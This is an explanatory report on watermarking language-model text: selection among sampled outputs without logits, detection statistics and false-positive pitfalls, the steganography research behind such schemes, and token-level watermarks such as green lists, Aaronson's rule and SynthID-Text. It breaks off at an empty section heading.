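# Watermarking language-model text by choosing among sampled candidates, without access to logits

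## What a text watermark is and what a user without logits can do

A text watermark is a hidden statistical signal in a piece of writing. Anyone who holds a secret number, called the key, can test the text to judge whether it came from a particular language model, service or user. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes a general form in which the key influences how a system produces the text. This makes the text correlate with the key, and a detector checks for that correlation.

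Suppose a company sells estate agents a writing tool that runs on another firm's language model. The company sends the model a prompt over the internet and gets text back. Months later, it finds a property listing online and wants to know whether its tool wrote it. Its reasons may be legal as well as commercial. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* covers the marking duties of generative AI providers under the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* tells firms that build products on the Claude models to assess their own duties under the Act.

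Most published watermarks are of no use to this company because they act inside the model as it picks each word, and they need the logits, which are the model's internal scores for every possible next word. The company receives only text. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) attributes this to the large amount of engineering needed to let outsiders apply such a watermark and to the security risk, since earlier research had shown that an attacker can steal parts of a commercial model through an interface that exposes logits.

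The model's owner may well add its own watermark, as Anthropic does. But according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), its key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing a text, not to identify a person or organisation. A listing from the writing tool and a student's chat with Claude carry the same mark. The company therefore needs its own key and a way to apply it to text it receives already written.

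### How a model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes one logit per token, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step.

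Anthropic uses the sentence "The weather today was cold and…" as an example. Suppose the only possible next words are "overcast", "grey" and "sugary", with logits of 3, 2.5 and −3. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 62%, 38% and 0.15%. At temperature 0.5, the first two become 73% and 27%, and "sugary" is almost ruled out. At temperature 2, they become 55% and 43%, and "sugary" rises to nearly 3%.

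Entropy measures how much the possible continuations vary. In bits, it is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. At temperature 1 the weather sentence has an entropy of 0.97 bits, almost that of a fair coin. After "2 + 2 =" the entropy is close to zero, because one token has nearly all the probability.

Low entropy weakens every kind of text watermark, because a watermark can only be encoded in choices that could have gone another way. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) used two models with public weights to test SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermark that influences the choice of each token. They generated code with and without the watermark from the same random seed. For between 25% and 31% of the samples, the two versions were identical, so no detector could tell them apart.

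The random draw also gives the company replies to choose from, since sending the same prompt twice usually returns two different ones. The company has sampling access, or black-box access, which means it can only request outputs and read them. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026), which deals with images, formally defines a scheme as black-box if its generator and detector interact with the model only by calling it.

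With sampling access, the company could edit each finished text, for instance by swapping in synonyms that score higher under the key. It could also have a second model, whose logits it does control, rewrite the text and insert a watermark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of rewriting. Alternatively, the company could request several outputs, score each with the key and keep one unchanged. This is a selection watermark, and its advantage is that the customer gets text the original model produced. The label "post-hoc" can mean either editing a finished text or choosing among finished outputs. Fernandez and colleagues use it for rewriting, but from here on this report uses it for choosing.

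### A key, a score and the best of four

The score comes from a keyed hash. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 converts any input into a large integer, and any change to the input produces an unrelated integer. Bahri and Wieting join the secret key to a short run of tokens, hash the result and use the integer to seed a pseudorandom number. Anyone with the key can recompute that number from the text alone, but it is effectively random to everyone else. *TextSeal* (2026), a token-level scheme, also relies on a function that always returns the same value between 0 and 1 for a given key, context and token.

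In a toy version the company hashes a whole sentence at once and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. It asks the model four times for the next sentence of a listing. (The scores below are invented.)

| Candidate | Keyed score |
|---|---|
| The kitchen looks onto a walled garden. | 0.31 |
| A walled garden lies just outside the kitchen. | 0.87 |
| From the kitchen there is a view of the walled garden. | 0.12 |
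| The kitchen opens onto a garden with old brick walls. | 0.58 |

The company keeps the sentence that scored 0.87, discards the others and asks for four candidates for the next sentence. The score is unrelated to quality, and with a different key another of the four would probably have scored highest.

In text that nobody selected with this key, sentence scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. The best of four does better. All four scores fall below a value $x$ with probability $x^4$, so the highest score has density $4x^3$ and its mean is

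$$\int_0^1 x \cdot 4x^3 \, dx = \frac{4}{5}.$$

A single sentence with a score of 0.87 is weak evidence of a watermark, because 13% of unmarked sentences score at least that high. An average near 0.8 over a few dozen sentences is much stronger evidence.

For $m$ candidates, the expected best score is $m/(m+1)$. Going from four candidates to sixteen quadruples the amount of text the company has to buy but raises this score only from 0.8 to 0.94. The margin over chance, $m/(m+1) - 1/2$, also appears in the lower bound that Bahri and Wieting prove for their own detector.

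The arithmetic assumes that the four candidates differ. If the model returns the same sentence four times, there is only one score, and its expected value is 0.5 again. If the four samples contain two distinct sentences, the expected highest score is 2/3. Selection therefore works less well when entropy is low, because the company pays for four samples but has few or no alternatives to choose from.

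The toy scheme is also fragile, because changing one word of a marked sentence makes the hash return an unrelated number, which removes that sentence's contribution to the watermark. Practical schemes therefore hash shorter runs of tokens or score a property that survives rewording.

### Deciding whether the mark is there

To check the listing it found, the company splits the text into sentences, hashes each with its key to get a score, and averages the scores. This doesn't require the model. The company then uses a hypothesis test to decide whether the average is high enough to indicate a watermark. The null hypothesis is that the text is unrelated to the key, and the p-value is the probability that an unrelated text would score at least as high as the listing.

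Suppose the listing has ten sentences and averages 0.75. Ten independent uniform scores reach that average about once in 400 tries, so the p-value is 0.0025. If the company flags every text with a p-value of 0.01 or less, its false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts it flags, should be 1%. In the toy example, this puts the threshold for ten sentences at an average of 0.71. The detection rate, the share of marked texts it flags, is then about 95%. With five sentences, the threshold rises to 0.79 and the detection rate drops to a little over half.

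Researchers often also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text outscores a randomly chosen unmarked one. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUC needs no threshold, which makes schemes easier to compare, but it can make a detector look much better than it is in use. For a single best-of-four sentence, the AUC is exactly 80%. But to hold false positives to 1% on a single sentence, the company must require a score of at least 0.99, and the best of four reaches that only 4% of the time. In *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2023) warned that two detectors with the same AUC of 99% can differ greatly in use, and noted that researchers had begun to report the detection rate at 1% false positives alongside the AUC.

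Measurements on real watermarks show the same dependence on length. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on prose and, at 1% false positives, detected 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. The AUC for full-length prose was 78% on one model and 82% on the other. For code it was 55% and 57%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's token-level watermark does better on short text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that it catches about 80% of 200-token passages before editing, at a 1% false-positive target. According to the law firm Freshfields, the EU code lets providers leave free-form text unmarked if it is shorter than 200 tokens.

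The 1% false positive rate may not hold for the key a company actually uses. The toy calculation treats the key as a fresh random draw, but the company picks one key and uses it for years. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suppose that 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The false positive rate averages 1% over all keys, but a provider who picked one of the bad keys would wrongly flag one human-written text in ten. Bad keys arise because real text repeats phrases. If a stock phrase happens to score high under a key, it raises the score of every text that contains it.

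Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys and found the problem in practice. In their reimplementation of OpenAI's watermark, the average false-positive rate over keys stayed near the advertised 1%, but some keys went well above it. A common remedy is to set the threshold by running the chosen key on a sample of unmarked text. That works only while later texts resemble the sample. On Python code, SynthID's calibrated detector missed its target rate with every key. Fernandez and colleagues instead tried 50 keys on unmarked text and kept the one whose p-values came closest to the theoretical prediction.

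Dao and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold instead. If the false positive rate averages at most $\alpha'\delta$ over all keys, then no more than a share $\delta$ of keys can have a rate above $\alpha'$. Setting both $\alpha'$ and $\delta$ to 0.5% means flagging a text only when its p-value is 0.000025 or less. In the toy example, this lowers the detection rate for ten-sentence texts from 95% to about 20%, and it takes around 25 sentences to reach 98%. A company that intends to accuse a customer of something should probably use the stricter threshold anyway.

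### Whether selection changes the text

A watermark is distortion-free if, averaged over random keys, every possible output keeps the probability it had without the mark. Best-of-four selection nearly has this property, because the key scores sentences at random and favours none in advance, but it fails when the samples contain duplicates. Suppose the four samples contain sentence A twice, and B and C once each. Picking one of the four at random would yield A half the time. The hash gives both copies of A the same score, however, so A, B and C each win for one third of keys. Best-of-four selection therefore produces the model's likelier sentences too rarely, and Bahri and Wieting's scheme includes a correction for this.

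The guarantee covers only a single output, averaged over keys, which is narrower than its name suggests. With one fixed key, the scheme picks the same sentences whenever they appear among the candidates, so repeated replies to the same prompt become more alike than they would otherwise be, as Nemecek and colleagues point out for token-level schemes. A customer could not notice this from one listing, but might after asking for twenty versions of it.

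### Machine, service or user

People use watermarks to answer three different questions, and watermarks are least useful for determining whether a machine wrote a text. A match is evidence that the watermarked system helped produce the text, perhaps only by translating or copy-editing it. The lack of a match means very little, because the text may come from a person or from a different model with a different key. Commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram address this question without a key by looking for features typical of machine prose. Their accuracy depends on how much machine prose differs from human prose, and OpenAI withdrew its own detector of this type in 2023, citing low accuracy.

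The estate agents' supplier needs only a single key to test whether its own service produced the text. Its mark can coexist with one from the model's owner. Bahri and Wieting describe a chain of firms in which each resells the next one's model and selects among candidates with its own key. Every firm can test for its own mark without knowing whether the others exist.

To find out which customer generated the listing, the company could give each customer a separate key and see which one matches, as Nemecek and colleagues note. Or it could use a multi-bit watermark, which carries a message such as a user number; *HiMark* (2026) contrasts this with a zero-bit mark, whose detector reports only whether the mark is present. Ten bits are enough to number a thousand customers. Either way, the company makes a thousand comparisons instead of one. If it tests an unmarked text against a thousand separate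 keys at a 1% false positive rate, it should expect about ten customers to match by accident. To keep the chance of any false match near 1%, it must require a p-value of at most about 0.00001 for each key, so it needs a considerably longer text.

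## Hiding a signal by choosing among outputs, 2002 to 2011

Cryptographers were hiding signals by choosing among natural outputs two decades before there was a need to watermark chatbot text. They were working on steganography, which means sending a secret message so that an observer cannot tell there is one. The usual setting, which Simmons introduced in 1983, is a prison. Alice and Bob want to plan an escape by letter, but a warden reads everything and will put them both in solitary confinement if anything looks like code. Alice therefore sends letters she might have written anyway, and hides the message in her choice of which ones to send.

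The company with the writing tool has much the same problem, since it too can only ask for outputs and pick.

### Drawing until the bit fits

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, assumed only that Alice can sample from some ordinary source. It might be a person writing email or a camera pointed at a busy scene, and she does not need to know its probabilities. Alice and Bob share a key $K$ and a counter $N$. A keyed function $F_K(N, c)$, such as a keyed hash, turns the counter and a candidate $c$ into a 0 or a 1. To hide one bit $m$, Alice follows these steps:

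1. Draw a candidate from the source, given everything sent so far.
2. If its keyed bit equals $m$, send it.
3. If not, draw a second candidate and send that one, whatever its bit.
4. Add 1 to the counter and move on to the next bit.

Bob applies the same function to each thing he receives and reads off the bits. Suppose Alice wants to hide 101 in three sentences of a letter. (The bits in brackets are invented.)

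| Bit to hide | First draw | Second draw | Bob reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It rained all morning. (1) | not needed | 1 |
| 0 | I finished my library book. (1) | The library was shut again. (0) | 0 |
| 1 | Supper was soup. (0) | We had soup for supper. (0) | 0 |

The third bit arrives wrong. The first draw fits half the time, and the second fits in half of the remaining cases, so each bit arrives correctly with probability 3/4, or less if the two draws sometimes coincide. To compensate, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in a 2009 journal version with the same title, have Alice send each bit many times and Bob take the majority. With fifteen copies, Bob is right about 98% of the time, provided the draws differ.

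Stopping after two draws keeps the letters natural. Let $p(d)$ be the probability that the source produces sentence $d$. Alice sends $d$ if she draws it first and its bit fits, or if the first draw fails and she draws $d$ second. For a random function, each case has probability $\tfrac{1}{2}p(d)$, so she sends $d$ with probability exactly $p(d)$.

In the conference version by Hopper and colleagues, Alice draws samples until one has the right keyed bit or she reaches a preset limit. This biases the output. Suppose a source produces sentence A half the time and sentences B and C a quarter of the time each. With a high limit, Alice sends A only about 42% of the time, because repeated draws of A all get the same keyed bit. The same problem spoils best-of-four selection. The corrected full version switched to two draws.

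With the correction, a warden who could tell Alice's letters from ordinary ones could also tell the keyed function from a truly random one, which is infeasible if the keyed function is good. Hopper and colleagues credit the protocol to earlier work and claim only this proof as new. They also proved that secure steganography is possible if and only if there are one-way functions, functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography also assumes that one-way functions exist.

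They named the source as the weakest point of their constructions. The proof requires independent draws from the same starting point, but a person asked to write the next sentence of a letter twice will remember the first attempt. A language model comes much closer to meeting this assumption because anyone can give it the same prompt and preceding text repeatedly. From 2023 onward, other researchers used the rule of drawing until an output fits to embed a digital signature in a model's text.

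The 2002 paper also considers a warden who edits the letters. Alice breaks each letter into short, overlapping runs of symbols, finds the run with the highest keyed score, and takes the bit from that run alone. Bob still reads the right bit if the edit preserves that run and creates none with a higher score. If 90% of the runs found in either the original or the edited letter appear in both, this happens about nine times in ten.

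### The price of a bit

Alice could hide more than one bit in each unit, the stretch of text she chooses at one time. To hide $w$ bits, she uses a keyed function with $2^w$ possible values and draws until the right value comes up, which takes $2^w$ draws on average. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, proved that she can't do much better. Any secure and reliable scheme that can only sample from its source needs at least $c \cdot 2^w$ draws per unit, where $c$ approaches $1/(2e)$, about 0.18, as security and reliability become perfect.

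The first half of the proof is a counting argument. If Alice makes at most $N$ draws in total to fill $l$ units, she can produce at most $\binom{N}{l}$ different texts. She needs a text for each of the $2^{lw}$ possible messages, so $N$ must be at least around $l\,2^w/e$. The second half shows that Alice can't avoid this bound by writing something herself instead of drawing it. Dedić and colleagues construct sources that produce only a secret subset of the possible documents. Anything Alice writes herself will probably fall outside that subset, and a warden who knows the source will catch it.

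The number of draws grows exponentially with the number of bits hidden in each unit. To hide 20 bits, Alice needs about 40 draws if she spreads them over 20 units, about 2,000 if she puts ten bits in each of two units, and about a million if she puts all 20 in one unit. Even a cleverer scheme that reached the lower bound would need some 190,000 draws for that single unit.

Dedić and colleagues also built a scheme that needs only $2^w$ draws and preserves the source's distribution exactly. When a candidate comes up a second time, the sender ignores its keyed value and makes a fresh random choice, accepting it with probability $2^{-w}$. This occasionally causes a decoding error. The error rate is at most $2^{w-h}$ per unit, where $h$ is the source's min-entropy, defined so that its most likely output has probability $2^{-h}$. With ten bits of min-entropy and four bits hidden, that is at most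 one unit in 64.

In their 2009 version, Hopper and colleagues proved that $t$ draws can hide at most $\log_2 t$ bits, a slightly tighter bound that applies to a narrower class of schemes. They also showed that the hidden bits cannot exceed the min-entropy of the source, however many draws are made. Dedić and colleagues concluded that any large improvement has to come from knowing something about the source. A sender who knows its probabilities can hide far more per unit with reasonable effort, but an outsider without the logits lacks this advantage.

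### Marking machine translations

Translation software was the first convenient source of alternatives in ordinary prose, since most sentences have several acceptable translations. In *Lost in Just the Translation*, Stutsman, Grothoff and colleagues (2006) used it to send hidden messages. The sender takes a public text, runs each sentence through several translation systems, and adds variants that imitate the mistakes these systems usually make. The sender then picks translations whose keyed hashes encode the message. The first few bits of each hash give a length, and that many of the following bits carry the message, so a sentence with many translations can hold more than a sentence with few. The receiver needs only the key and the translated text to recover the message.

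If a sender always aims for the same bit, the text carries a watermark instead of a message. If Alice always aimed for 1 under her two-draw rule, about three quarters of marked units would hash to 1, compared with half of the units in other text. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), most of whom worked at Google, did this with a larger set of candidates. Google's translation system learned from pairs of web pages in two languages, and some of those pages were machine-translated. They checked the pages' source code and found that 51% of the mined Tagalog–English material and 45% of the Hindi–English came from pages with translation plug-ins. A system trained on its own output would relearn its own mistakes, so they wanted to recognise that output and discard it.

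Their rule hashes each candidate translation to a string of bits and, in its simplest form, keeps the candidate with the largest share of ones. To test a document, the detector hashes every sentence, joins the bits and counts the ones. In unmarked text each bit is a fair coin flip, so the p-value for $x$ ones among $n$ bits is

$$\sum_{i=x}^{n} \binom{n}{i} 2^{-n}.$$

Sixty ones in a hundred bits, for example, gives a p-value of about 0.03. Venugopal and colleagues flagged anything below 0.05.

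They translated from English into Arabic, French, Hindi and Turkish, generating 100 alternatives for each sentence. The French documents averaged about 30 sentences. They measured quality with BLEU, a 0-to-100 score of overlap with human translations, on a separate set of about 5,500 sentences. The unmarked French system scored 26.45, and they treated a loss of 0.2 points as acceptable. In a refined rule, they weighed the gain in signal against the drop in quality, which they estimated from either a candidate's rank or the translation system's own score for it.

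| Rule, for French | Marked text detected | BLEU loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest signal among the top two candidates | almost 90% | about 0.4 |
| Signal weighed against rank | 76% | 0.2 |
| Signal weighed against the system's cost | 85% | 0.2 |
| The same, hashing runs of 3 to 5 words | 77% | 0.2 |

For the other three languages, the cost-weighted rule with whole-sentence hashing detected over 90% at the same loss of quality. These are good results for 2011, but the threshold is loose. A 5% false positive rate is tolerable when a mistake only removes one page from a training set, but unsuitable for accusing anyone. The observed false positive rates ranged from 1.8% to 7.5%, depending on the language and what was hashed.

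The method in the last row of the table hashes short runs of words rather than whole sentences, so changing a word affects only the runs that contain it. Venugopal and colleagues expected this to make the mark more robust to editing, but they measured only how much it weakened detection, not how many marks survived an edit. They also found that hashing single words raised false positives far above the intended rate, because a few common words make up much of any document.

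The cause of this loss of quality does not apply to chatbots. A translation system of that period normally output its top-ranked candidate, so choosing any other meant using one the system had ranked lower. A language model usually draws its reply at random, so none of ten samples is the best by default.

### How much one choice can carry

The bounds on steganography concern messages, but a similar logarithm limits a plain watermark. With $N$ different candidates instead of four, the highest keyed score has density $N u^{N-1}$, while the score of unmarked text has density 1 everywhere. A detector can compare the two by taking the logarithm of their ratio at the score it observes. The average of that logarithm over marked text is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one unit supplies:

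$$D = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \ln N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The last step uses the average of $\ln u$ under this density, which is $-1/N$. The result is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The same expression appears in work on improving model outputs by sampling several and keeping the one with the highest quality score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as an upper bound on how far this practice moves a model from its usual behaviour.

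| Candidates $N$ | Nats per choice | Nats per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.006 |

Sampling fifty candidates instead of ten takes five times as much computation but only about doubles the evidence. Five candidates give the most evidence per candidate.

Evidence from separate choices adds up, however, so many small choices beat one large one. Suppose the company wants a listing of 20 sentences and will pay for ten times that much text. If it requests ten complete listings and keeps one, it gets 1.4 nats of evidence. If it requests ten versions of each sentence in turn and keeps one of each, it generates the same amount of text and gets 28 nats. It would need about four trillion complete listings to get that much from a single choice. WaterMax, a scheme from 2024, splits its text into chunks for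 this reason.

The difference is just as large in terms of p-values. With a single choice, the company needs nearly 28,000 candidates for an even chance of reaching the strict threshold of 0.000025. If it chooses the best of four candidates for each of fourteen sentences, 56 candidates give it slightly better than even odds with the best available test.

The company can't go on shrinking the units, because short stretches of text have few plausible alternatives. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a bound for sources whose outputs repeat. An output with probability $p$ contributes at most

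$$\ln \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

to the divergence, and this never exceeds $\ln(1/p)$. If a unit has only two possible continuations, each with probability one half, the ceiling is 0.69 nats even with a thousand candidates. A detector that sees only the score of the kept text gets still less, 0.19 nats, because it doesn't know what the alternative was.

All of this evidence comes from a shift in what the company publishes, even though the model would naturally write every candidate. Under any one key, half of the sentences the model writes score below the median. Best-of-ten selection publishes one of these only when all ten candidates score below the median, which happens about once in a thousand choices.

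Alice avoids the problem with her counter, which gives her a fresh function for every unit, so no sentence is permanently favoured. A watermark detector may have to work on a paragraph cut from the middle of a listing, without the counter's value. Dedić and colleagues showed that if the sender drops the counter and uses one function throughout, the warden's advantage over guessing is at most about $2l^2/2^h$, where $l$ is the number of units, each carrying one bit, and $h$ is the source's min-entropy in bits. Over a thousand units, this bound is less than two in a million at 40 bits of min-entropy, but at 20 bits it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. A fixed key is therefore safest on long, varied passages and most likely to show in short stock sentences that the model would otherwise repeat.

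## Watermarks in the choice of each token, and the first substitutes for outsiders, 2022 to 2024

Unlike Alice, the owner of a language model knows the probability of every possible next token, so its software can favour tokens that fit a key without drawing several candidates and discarding most of them. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers used these probabilities to build watermarks that add less than 1% to the time a model takes to write. The company with the writing tool can't use these watermarks, but any scheme it does use has to compete with them.

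### A bonus for green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the best-known token-level scheme. It works like this at each token:

1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. The software hashes the previous token with the key and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
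4. The software adds a fixed bonus $\delta$ to the logit of every green token, applies the softmax and draws a token.

In the weather example, the model gave "overcast" 62% and "grey" 38%. If "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, a bonus of 2 raises "grey" to 82%. With the colours reversed, "grey" falls to 8%.

The detector needs the key and the text but no logits. It rebuilds the green list for each position, counts the green tokens and computes

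$$z = \frac{\text{green count} - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. In 200 unmarked tokens with $\gamma = 0.5$, about 100 are green, with a standard deviation of 7.07. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a text when $z$ exceeded 4, which here takes 129 green tokens. Unmarked text gets that far about three times in 100,000, close to the strict threshold that followed from Dao and colleagues' rule.

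They tested this on about 500 continuations of news articles, each 200 tokens long, from OPT-1.3B, a small public model. With a bonus of 2, the texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, for a $z$ of 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. The detection rate fell to 76.7% with a bonus of 1 and rose to 99.6% with a bonus of 5.

Most of the misses were low-entropy texts, typically passages the model had memorised and reproduced almost word for word. The detector missed none of the texts in the top three quarters by entropy. A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. That can easily change whether the model writes "overcast" or "grey", but it has little effect after "2 + 2 =". If the model gives "4" a probability of 99.9%, "4" still comes out at least 99.3% of the time, even when it is red and every alternative is green. The text therefore stays correct, but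 that token provides almost no evidence of the watermark.

Repeated phrases can inflate the count in human text, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair of tokens only once. They also consider hashing several previous tokens instead of one. This makes it harder for an outsider to work out the lists by collecting marked text, but each edit then weakens the watermark more, because with a window of five tokens, changing one word changes the lists for the next five positions. They recommend a window of two or three tokens.

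### Measuring what the bonus costs

The green list isn't distortion-free. The four ways to colour "overcast" and "grey" green or red are about equally likely. Averaged over them, "grey" appears 41% of the time instead of 38%, so the bonus shifts the text slightly towards words to which the model gave lower probabilities. Researchers usually measure the damage with perplexity, which is higher when a language model gives the text a lower probability.

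The same bonus does more harm in some places than in others, because the green list sometimes contains the words the model wanted and sometimes doesn't. Deng, Seif and Xie (2026), in *Watermarkability*, therefore fix the result and measure the effort. They ask how far the model's probabilities must move for the green tokens to reach a total probability $\tau$. If these tokens start with a total of $M$, and $M$ is below $\tau$, the smallest possible change is

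$$\tau \ln\frac{\tau}{M} + (1-\tau)\ln\frac{1-\tau}{1-M}.$$

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity that measured the evidence from a single choice in best-of-$N$ selection. Raising the green tokens' total probability to 99% gives a divergence of 0.07 nats if they already have 90% of the probability, 0.64 nats if they have half, and 2.2 nats if they have a tenth. A developer can average the divergence over many contexts and lists to get one figure for a model and a watermark rule before marking any text.

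Deng and colleagues checked the measure on two models with six rules each. It correlated closely with the rise in log perplexity after watermarking ($r = 0.929$). But they used a bonus of 20, which forces nearly every generated token to come from the list, so the result is weaker evidence about the small bonuses a chatbot would need.

They also trained a small add-on that moves probability towards suitable words on the requested list, then added only as much of the bonus as was still needed. Perplexity was 46% lower than with the fixed bonus on the tiny OPT-125M, but only 5% lower on the much larger Qwen3-8B, where two of the six rules showed no improvement.

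### Choosing the largest $u^{1/p}$

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, had already found a way to avoid the cost in quality. He outlined it in November 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* and gave the exact rule on the podcast AXRP (2023). A keyed function gives each possible next token $i$ a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, which depends on that token and the few before it. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

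$$u_i^{1/p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability, computed from the logits.

Suppose "overcast" gets $u = 0.60$ and "grey" gets 0.80. Their values are $0.60^{1/0.62} = 0.44$ and $0.80^{1/0.38} = 0.56$, so the model writes "grey". "Sugary", which has a probability of 0.15%, would need a $u$ above 0.999 to be chosen instead.

The rule preserves the probabilities exactly. Since $u_i$ is uniform, the chance that $u_i^{1/p_i}$ falls below $x$ is $x^{p_i}$. Token $i$ wins with value $x$ if it has that value and all the others are lower, so its chance of winning is

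$$\int_0^1 p_i x^{p_i - 1} \prod_{j \neq i} x^{p_j}\, dx = \int_0^1 p_i\, x^{\left(\sum_j p_j\right) - 1} dx = p_i,$$

because the probabilities sum to 1.

The integrand is the constant $p_i$, so the winning value is uniform, whichever token wins. The score of a winner with probability $p$ is therefore $u = x^{p}$ with $x$ uniform, and its mean is $1/(1+p)$. A winner with a probability of one quarter scores 0.8 on average, the same as the best of four candidates in selection, but the model's owner generates only one text instead of four. A token that was certain to win has a uniform score and contributes no evidence.

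To test a text, the detector recomputes each $u$ and adds up $\ln\frac{1}{1-u}$. Unmarked text averages 1 per token. A marked token averages 1.5 if its probability was one half, and about 2.1 if it was one quarter. If every token were a choice between two equally likely words, a marked text of 200 tokens would have an average total score of 300, while an unmarked one would average 200 with a standard deviation of 14.

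Real text contains many near-certain tokens, so detecting the watermark takes more text. On AXRP, Aaronson said he had proved that the number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, so halving the entropy quadruples the text required. In a prototype built by Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough.

The mark survives a few inserted or deleted words, because most short runs of tokens stay intact, but it doesn't survive paraphrasing by another model. It also removes all randomness from generation, so with a fixed key the same prompt always produces the same reply, as *MirrorMark* (2026) notes. A user who asks for another version gets the first one again.

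In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) treat watermarking as an optimisation problem, in which the software raises the expected score as far as a limit on distortion allows. The green list is the best solution if the limit applies under every key, and Aaronson's rule is the best if it applies only to the average over keys. They prove that an optimal scheme under the average limit always gives the same answer to a fixed prompt. To avoid this, Aaronson suggested mixing in some truly random choices and accepting a weaker mark.

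*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2023) kept the rule but drew the random numbers from a long secret sequence instead of hashing the preceding words. The detector, which needs neither the prompt nor the model, aligns the text with the sequence and allows for insertions and deletions, so adding or cutting a word doesn't break the alignment.

In late 2025, Aaronson wrote in *Theory and AI Alignment* that OpenAI had never deployed his method, partly because it feared that customers who disliked watermarks would move to a competitor. By 2026 the company had a token-level watermark, the one that Rijo tested.

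### A tournament between tokens

Google deployed one first. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe SynthID-Text, which marks replies from the Gemini chatbot. With three rounds, it chooses a token as follows:

1. Hash the last four tokens with the key. This gives every token in the vocabulary three pseudorandom bits, one for each round.
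2. Draw eight tokens from the model's probabilities, allowing repeats, and pair them at random.
3. In each pair, keep the token whose first bit is higher, and settle ties at random.
4. Pair the four survivors and compare second bits, then compare the third bits of the last two. The winner is the next token.

Each match picks the better of two candidates for a single token, so the scheme is related to Bahri and Wieting's. The detector averages the bits of all tokens in a text, and this average is 0.5 for unmarked text.

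Let $g_i$ be the bit of token $i$ in one round and $P$ the total probability of tokens whose bit is 1. A token with bit 1 wins if it meets a token with bit 0, or if it wins the coin toss against another 1. Working this through for both kinds of token gives a new probability of

$$p_i\,(1 + g_i - P).$$

Over random keys, $g_i$ and $P$ both average one half and cancel, so the token keeps its probability $p_i$. The watermark is weaker at low entropy because one round raises the expected bit from 0.5 to $0.5 + \tfrac{1}{4}D$, where $D$ is the chance that two draws give different tokens. For the weather sentence, $D$ is 0.47, so the expected bit rises to 0.62. After "2 + 2 =", the two competitors are nearly always both "4", so the match has almost no effect.

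Each round uses up some of the remaining entropy, so the next one adds less to the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues normally use 30 rounds, which would require drawing about a billion tokens to choose one if every candidate were actually sampled. Software with access to the logits can instead apply the formula 30 times to the table of probabilities. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) uses the same shortcut. An outsider, who doesn't have the logits, would have to draw all the tokens.

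The tournament leaves some chance in the result, so replies to the same prompt vary more than under Aaronson's rule. When a four-token context recurs within a reply, the software switches the watermark off for that token. This extends the distortion-free guarantee from single tokens to whole replies. Dathathri and colleagues point out that researchers had used "distortion-free" for both guarantees, and for stronger ones covering several replies. SynthID-Text also has a setting that strengthens the watermark by using more than two competitors per match, but this distorts the text.

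Google tested whether users noticed the watermark by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked version of the model and an equal number to the ordinary one. Over roughly 20 million responses, the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 percentage points and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02. Both differences favoured the watermarked version, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller test with 3,000 questions, raters who compared answers side by side found no significant difference in any of five aspects of quality, including correctness and helpfulness. This is unusually good evidence that a watermark can preserve quality, but it doesn't show how well the watermark can be detected. In Nemecek and colleagues' detection tests, SynthID-Text did rather poorly on 200-token passages.

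### Why the extra cost is so small

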